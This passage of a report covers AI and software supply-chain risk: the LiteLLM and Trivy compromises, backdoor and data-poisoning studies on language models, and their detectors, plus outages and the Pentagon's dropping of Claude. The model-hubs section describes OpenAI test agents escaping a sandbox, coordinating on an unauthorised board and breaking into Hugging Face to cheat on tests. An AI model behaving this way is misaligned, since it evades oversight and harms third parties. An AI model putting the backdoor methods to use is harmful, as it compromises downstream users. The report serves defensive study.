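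CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count" (The Hacker News, 2026). The company worked out whose machine each file came from, mainly using the machine's identity and the email domains of people who had contributed code. It labelled the published matches as high or medium confidence. Some may be wrong, for instance if an employee contributed to an outside project from a work address. Even a correct match doesn't show that anyone used the stolen keys, or that the keys gave access to anything important. The collection may also be incomplete, so the true number of exposed organisations could be higher.

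SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that 95% of the organisations in the data were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on PyPI. Only about 125 organisations had their first known exposure after that. The attackers had already been collecting credentials for five days, starting on the day they published the malicious version of Trivy. Most of the collection therefore probably came from Trivy, although Hudson Rock and many news reports attribute all of it to LiteLLM.

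The figure of 125 organisations is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. Many of the downloads must have been repeats by the same pipelines, and some of the organisations exposed through Trivy may have installed the malicious LiteLLM as well. The archive may also contain only part of what the attackers took on 24 March. Without more data, nobody outside the investigation can say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

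There is little public evidence on critical services. CyberInsider reports that the domains include those of major technology, industrial, financial and telecommunications companies. Finance and telecommunications are critical sectors, but a bank's appearance in the data doesn't mean the attackers could reach its payment systems. The stolen file might equally have come from a team that tests the bank's website.

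Mercor, a start-up that provides data labelling for AI developers, was the first organisation to confirm that the attackers had reached it, according to Hartman (2026), an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center. Mercor blamed the LiteLLM attack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was the most prominent public body to confirm a breach at that point.

### The European Commission breach

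CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reported that the Commission had been using a malicious version of Trivy, which it received through normal software updates. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a secret key to one of the Commission's accounts with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and used a scanning tool to look for more credentials. They also added a new key to an existing user to make their presence harder to notice.

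CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It bases this on the date, the kind of credentials the attackers wanted, and the Commission's use of the compromised version at the time. Hudson Rock also found a log in the stolen files that shows cloud keys from the Commission's build system, which supports this conclusion.

The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, about suspicious activity in the account and an abnormal rise in network traffic. The next day, the Commission informed CERT-EU and disabled the keys. By then the attackers had copied the data that ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, published on 28 March. The published data came to 340 gigabytes, or 91.7 gigabytes compressed.

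The data included names, usernames, email addresses and at least 51,992 files related to outgoing emails. Most of these were automatic notices with little or no content, but some were replies to messages people had sent in and could contain the original text. CERT-EU had not finished analysing the databases when it published its account.

The stolen key gave access to so much data because the cloud account was part of the system behind europa.eu, the platform that hosts public websites for the Commission and other EU bodies. The stolen data relates to the websites of up to 71 of the platform's clients, including 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The Commission began meeting the affected clients on 31 March, three days after the data became public.

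Sharing therefore spread the harm in two steps. Many organisations ran the same scanner, Trivy, so one malicious release could steal keys from many of them. One of those organisations, the Commission, ran a website platform for dozens of others, so one of its keys gave access to data from all of them. These clients could lose data even if they did not use Trivy themselves. If each had kept its website in a separate cloud account with its own keys, the theft of one key would probably have affected only one client. Counts of exposed organisations miss these clients, since a list of domains might well include the Commission once and leave out the 29 other bodies.

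The shared platform did make the repair simpler, because the Commission could cut off the attackers' access for all 71 clients at once.

The breach was a serious loss of data for a core government body, but the attackers did not take any website offline or alter its contents, and CERT-EU observed no interruption of service. The stolen key might have let them move into the Commission's other cloud accounts, but investigators had found no sign that they did. The Commission also said that its internal systems were unaffected.

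CERT-EU's account doesn't mention any AI system, but the breach is related to the LiteLLM compromise because both organisations ran the same scanner. AI developers build their products with largely the same tools as other developers, so an operator that looks for risks only in its AI models would overlook a component like Trivy.

### The second LiteLLM attack

More attacks on software registries followed. On 11 May, Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two packages on PyPI, including the official library of the AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's service without using that library.

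On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI coding agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and identified which keys it had to cancel, but never cancelled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, explains how this led to a second malicious release.

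The tool was an experiment in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed access to GitHub, so the team had given the tool a token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, though the team could have used one that allowed only a few actions. On 10 October, more than four months after the file appeared, an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took the token. It gave the attacker control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories without any further identity check. The attacker then made the company's automated processes reveal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

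With three people's tokens, the attacker could make changes that looked like normal teamwork. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release process fetch a malicious copy of the library, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway.

As another safeguard, LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. But the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish fixes more often, temporarily allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang doubt that requiring the office device would have prevented the attack, because the owner's token could have removed that rule as well.

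LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October (LiteLLM, 2026). After the March attack, the company had separated the steps in its pipeline, reduced its use of permanent publishing credentials and started signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. These measures made it harder to publish a fake release from outside, but they were much less useful against an attacker who controlled the release process.

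| | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that remained valid | Some of Trivy's, after the change of 1 March | The master key that LiteLLM exposed on 27 May |
| How the malicious version reached PyPI | The attackers uploaded it with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own pipeline published it |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000, by PyPI's count | About 49,000, by Wiz's count |
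| LiteLLM's official Docker images | Safe | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

Organisations that used the official Docker images had been safe in March, but in October the labels for the latest and the stable version both pointed to malicious images. The images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI blocked the package, because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access. Customers using the private enterprise version were unaffected.

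The table implies about 470 downloads a minute in October, compared with about 780 in March. The October rate may be lower because more users had learned not to install the newest version automatically. But the time of day or the way the two organisations counted could also explain the difference, so it is weak evidence that habits had improved.

The October malware collected much the same credentials as in March, along with passwords saved in web browsers. KIberblick reports that it also took the keys to AI suppliers' services from the gateway's database. Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill.

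No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when Martin's article appeared. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data from the March campaign did not become widely known until August, and many organisations in it may not have known their credentials were there.

### Bad releases without a criminal behind them

An ordinary programming error can spread the same way as malware. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM contained a fault that affected people who used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, through Amazon's AI service. The fault stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed. The answers were still correct, but customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. The fault was visible only in their bills and in a technical measure of reuse. A fault that made the answers slightly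 worse might have taken longer to find.

An AI agent could, in principle, also publish a bad release by mistake. LiteLLM's experimental tool contained a token meant to let AI agents propose code changes, but the token gave control of every repository. Even if no attacker had found the tool, an agent that misunderstood its task and could use such a token freely might have published a faulty version.

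## How a compromised or faulty model spreads

A defect can also be in the model itself, where nobody can find it by reading code. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the base model behind the water company's assistant had a backdoor, the assistant could answer ordinary questions correctly but advise the engineer to ignore the alarm when a work order contains a certain string. The hospital's tool, which shares that base model, may react to the same string in a patient's notes.

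Buyers usually test a model on typical cases and count the errors. That test reveals a backdoor only if one of the cases contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a tester has no realistic chance of guessing it.

The table lists five places where a defect can enter. Suppliers adapt a base model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A document store is the collection of files that an assistant searches before it answers.

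| Where the defect enters | Who could introduce it | Who inherits it | Why acceptance tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of a base model | Anyone who can publish text that the developer collects | Everyone who builds on the model | The model behaves normally without the trigger |
| Weights of a finished model | An insider, an intruder, or someone who republishes an altered copy | Everyone who uses that copy | A small change can leave general ability intact |
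| Fine-tuning data | A contractor who writes examples, or the seller of a dataset | Customers of every firm that trained on the data | The test cases often come from the same source as the training data |
| Document store | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Every assistant that searches the store | The bad document may arrive after the test, and it affects only some questions |
| False model under a trusted name | Anyone who can imitate or take over the publisher's account | Everyone whose software fetches the model by name | The false model may be a copy of the genuine one with a backdoor added |

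A bad document is the easiest of these to fix, because the operator can delete it. An operator that finds a false model can return to the genuine one. A defect from training usually remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model, since nobody can patch weights line by line.

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model after it has been trained. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) includes a technique called BadEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the model's weights. Poisoned training data has attracted more attention, however, because it requires no access to the developer's systems.

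### Poisoning the training data

Developers train base models on huge collections of text from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Planting that many documents seemed impractical, and increasingly so as models grew.

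Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker could succeed with far fewer poisoned documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with an extract of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

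The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers counted it as working if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. A larger training set gave no protection by itself. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training text, yet the backdoor was about as strong.

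Gibberish output could make a hospital's assistant unusable, but it would not make the assistant carry out a harmful act chosen by the attacker. The models also had not gone through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. In a smaller experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not determine whether a more dangerous backdoor would last long enough to reach users.

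In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again.

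The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's own machines, so an attacker who used it would not need to do anything after the poisoning.

With the file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. A chance of about 8% on each independent try would be enough to produce that figure. The rates for the two smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. With the rare characters, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%.

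Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, none of the poisoned agents issued the command. Screening the training text would also be difficult, because the most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were easier to spot and much less effective, with a success rate of 3.2% for the file path.

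This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, far more than the gibberish attack. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare characters still worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. They did not test the file path at that level, so the number of documents it needs is unknown. The often-cited figure of 250 documents comes from a crude backdoor in an unfinished model and is probably too low for a malicious command in a finished product. However, the attack worked better in larger models, and commercial models are much larger than the ones in this experiment.

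Attackers may also target the smaller datasets that developers later use for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or in the documents it retrieves.

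### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A software firm that builds on a base model often fine-tunes it for its own customers. If fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, a compromised base model would endanger far fewer operators. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive a developer's safety training, but they had added those backdoors by fine-tuning, after the main training.

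*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning by a downstream user. The trigger is the length of the input, so there is no suspicious word to find. When the input reaches the right length, the model reveals its system prompt, the instructions that a supplier gives a model and may want to keep confidential. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, a task unrelated to the backdoor, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base model, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject it.

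Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents a method for doing this in models that control robots. The method identifies the parts of a model that change least during fine-tuning and plants the backdoor only there. The trigger can be an everyday object in the camera's view, such as a blue mug. The researchers built the poisoned training examples in simulated environments, so the work does not show the attack succeeding on a robot in use at a factory or hospital.

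Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor, as the drop to 40% suggests, but a supplier can't rely on it to remove the backdoor. The operator also can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone, because nobody downstream knows which trigger to try.

### Traits that pass through a model's output

Developers often train one model on text written by another, because that is cheaper than paying people to write it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that do not appear in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes says it loves cats when asked about its favourite animal.

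A supplier that bought and inspected such a dataset would see only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the model's internal activity. Students trained on data from a teacher pushed in that direction mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model. When the researchers removed the direction from the training data, the effect disappeared. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also picked up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's known bias might miss some of them.

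The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular low-cost method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Neither condition is rare, since many firms use LoRA to fine-tune the same few open models. But these experiments do not establish that a backdoor with a trigger, which is much more complex than a fondness for cats, would pass on in the same way.

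### Searching for planted behaviour

Some detectors examine a whole model before anyone uses it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the fact that models tend to memorise some of their training data. It prompts a suspect model to produce text, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. In six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all.

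Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no false alarms among them. If the rate were 5%, an agency that scanned 1,000 models, one of which had a backdoor, would get about 50 false alarms and have roughly a one-in-eight chance of missing the backdoor.

The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not cover the scanner's other steps, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning is harder to recover than a fixed string.

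Another approach looks for traces of the backdoor in the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the first version of the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models. These two differed only in their smaller learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. After a correction, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. An operator who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model could easily get similar false alarms because of some other training setting. A customer of a hosted model cannot use this method, because the supplier keeps the weights.

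Detectors can instead monitor a model while it runs and raise an alarm when an input seems to activate a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several such detectors. On a simple trigger that the model had learned well, all of them scored above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that use only the model's internal activity did worse on a complex trigger that depended on context.

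False alarms are a bigger burden for this kind of detector, because it checks every request. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests one on models that handle both images and text. In an image-search task, it caught 92.4% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of the normal ones. In a second task, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the others. Even at the lower rate, a hospital that sent 10,000 normal requests a day would get 260 false alarms a day. The researchers also calibrated the detector against this type of backdoor, whereas an operator would not know which type to expect.

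### From experiments to live services

Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves, and the models were not running critical services. The experiments leave little doubt that the attacks can work, but they can't show how often anyone has tried them on a hospital or a power company.

Attacks on other parts of the supply chain are better documented. Plexal and GCSCC list notable attacks and incidents at several layers, including malware at the chip manufacturer TSMC in 2018, the malicious SolarWinds software update of 2020 and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. None of their examples involves a backdoor in a model's weights, but they did not aim for a complete list.

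Attackers may have easier methods than poisoning training data. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, and may never learn whether the poison worked. The malicious LiteLLM releases, by contrast, began stealing credentials within minutes. This reasoning applies less to a government that wants hidden access to another country's services and can wait for years.

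A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator sees nothing unusual until someone uses the trigger, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Model hubs

A model hub is a website where people publish models and datasets for others to download. Hubs save a great deal of work, but they let attackers reach many organisations from one place.

Some files on a hub can run code. Older model formats, for example, may contain instructions that the computer carries out while it loads the weights, so opening such a file is as risky as running an unknown program. Rapid7, a security company, warns that models, datasets and the scripts that load them often behave like executable code. Newer formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

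Another weakness is that programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the newcomer can publish a different model at the same address, and programs that still use that address will download it. The attackers who moved Trivy's version labels also exploited programs that use a name without checking what it points to.

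In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the best-known hub. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside assessment by AI evaluators, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the solutions.

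The agents got into Hugging Face by uploading datasets, which its servers process automatically. One dataset caused a server to return its private files, including credentials. Another contained a template that made a server run the agents' commands.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | The agents ran code on 41 server processes and gained full control of at least one machine |
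| Internal systems | The agents took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Hugging Face's own software | The agents changed a private repository and proposed a code change, but it never reached a release |
| Private customer content | The agents accessed five datasets |
| Public models, datasets and applications | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
| Published packages and container images | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean |

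Hugging Face reported the findings about public models and packages in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still investigating. The figure of five customer datasets comes from the company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The names and files of those datasets suggested a connection with the agents' tests.

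Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that no unauthorised package was released, which is reassuring for organisations that download models from the hub, but that the agents did obtain write permissions. They had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that these allowed changes to the users' accounts. An attacker with those credentials and a different goal could have tried to replace models the users had published.

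The agents put a false component under a trusted name inside OpenAI by exploiting a flaw in the company's package service. A request for a trusted container image (a bundle like LiteLLM's Docker image) could then return their version instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had run the false image. The agents wanted it to help them pass a test, but a criminal could use the same technique to distribute an altered model.

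### Defects that nobody planted

A model can also have a blind spot, a type of case it handles badly, perhaps because its training data contained few examples. Suppose 50 benefits agencies use the same model to summarise applications, and it misreads the payslips of seasonal workers. All 50 agencies then make the same mistake about these workers. Switching to another supplier may not help much, because models from different companies often share errors.

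Each agency's tests could easily miss the problem. If seasonal workers submit one application in 500 and an agency tests the model on 200 random applications, the test has a 67% chance of including none from seasonal workers. Together, the 50 agencies would test 10,000 applications, including about 20 from seasonal workers. Someone who saw all the results might notice a consistent error, but no single agency would see them all.

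Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a weak model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a leading supplier of hospital records software. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

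At one hospital, the model was substantially less accurate than Epic had reported. That result can't show how many cases the model missed elsewhere, because patients and alert settings differ between hospitals. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures without testing the model on its own patients would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

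## What happens when a shared service fails or is withdrawn

A critical service can lose a component even if nobody has stolen or poisoned anything. The supplier may send out a faulty update or retire an old version, its servers may go down, or a dispute may end the supply.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were at hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres.

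Falcon regularly receives files of rules that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a type of rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

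CrowdStrike had run twelve automated tests on this type of rule, but all accepted anything in the 21st field. Its checking software expected 21 values, so it approved the new rules. The company then sent the rule file to customers everywhere instead of starting with a small group. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon still received it, because that setting did not apply to rule files.

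CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected. Those that had crashed often could not download the correction, because they crashed again whenever they started. A technician usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and many encrypted computers also needed a recovery key. Delta Air Lines said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers, which would take 10,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system took days to catch up after the servers were running again.

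Emergency phone lines failed in several US states, including Alaska, where the police published alternative numbers. In England, the failure disrupted the appointment and records system that most family doctors use. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had been scanning hospital networks from outside, reported in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals had disruptions that day. They counted 1,098 hospital services that went down, including 239 that directly affected patients, and found that 58% of the total were back within six hours. CrowdStrike disputes the study. Scans from outside cannot prove what caused each disruption, and a separate Microsoft cloud outage overlapped with the failure.

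By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was practically complete.

The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Healthcare and banking accounted for more than half of that. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses. Its estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and the rest of the world. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike.

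The faulty rules that caused the failure were separate from Falcon's AI models. It is still the best measured case of one supplier stopping many critical services, with figures for the computers, hospitals, flights and losses, and a detailed technical explanation. A hosted AI model would probably fail less destructively, because the water company's computers would still start without the assistant. AI software that runs on operators' own machines and updates itself could fail much as Falcon did.

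### Cloud and model-provider outages

In an outage, the operator's own computers work but cannot reach a service they depend on. Three large cloud and network outages occurred within a month in late 2025. OpenAI had two long outages in the year before.

| Outage | Duration | Cause | Some of the services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | More than 4 hours | New monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage its servers | ChatGPT and the models that other firms build on |
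| OpenAI, 10 June 2025 | More than 12 hours | A routine update disconnected many of the servers that run its models | ChatGPT and the models that other firms build on |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Two automated processes conflicted and left a directory entry empty | The UK tax authority's website, several British banks |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | More than 8 hours | A faulty configuration change | Heathrow Airport's website, Alaska Airlines' online check-in, voting in the Scottish Parliament |
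| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 6 hours, the first 3 the worst | An oversized file crashed the software that handles web traffic | ChatGPT, Claude, New Jersey's public transport website |

The Amazon outage was a common-cause failure for Amazon's customers and a cascade within the company. It began with an empty entry in the directory that tells programs where to find DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had fallen so far behind that recovery took most of the day.

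The Cloudflare outage involved an AI component, but the machine-learning model itself was not at fault. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and uses the model to identify automated visitors. A database change duplicated entries in the list of features that the model examines. The list then exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, which caused the software to crash.

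A user who tried to switch from ChatGPT to Claude that morning might have found both unavailable, because both companies' websites relied on Cloudflare. Failures at the data centres that model suppliers rent can also interrupt their services. In late December 2024, a power failure at a data centre run by OpenAI's cloud supplier took ChatGPT down for several hours.

The beta-factor model can be used to estimate roughly how much a second supplier helps. Suppose each of two hosted models is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime came from a shared cause, this would rise to about four and a half hours. Even then, a second supplier would remove about nine-tenths of the downtime.

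OpenAI's accounts of its outages don't include the number of hospitals or public agencies that lost a tool. The harm depends on what staff do during the outage. A four-hour outage is a nuisance if the program drafts letters, but it could be dangerous if the program sorts emergency calls and staff can't sort them by hand.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude, although the model still worked. Until then, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The department used it mainly to summarise information, and it had no direct connection to weapons.

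The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

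Anthropic refused a final demand on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told most agencies to stop using its products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to stop, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let it exclude the company's products from its own systems and from work done for it by contractors. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

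Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the department's reasons, which came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The California court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

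The department had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one under the second law, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It also thought the lack of a kill switch did not settle the question, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department "cannot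 utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling leaves the second designation in force.

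The majority's remark about new versions applies to every supplier, including one that cannot reach the copy already in use.

### How long the replacement took

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that exchanging one model for another is simple. The work around the model takes longer, because staff have to disconnect each tool that uses it and the replacement has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system.

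On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* that the Pentagon had used Claude in that war even after the president's order. In June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

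On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, and that the work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the department had replaced Claude with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) also puts the withdrawal more than a month after the deadline. The replacement therefore took about seven months from the order of 6 March.

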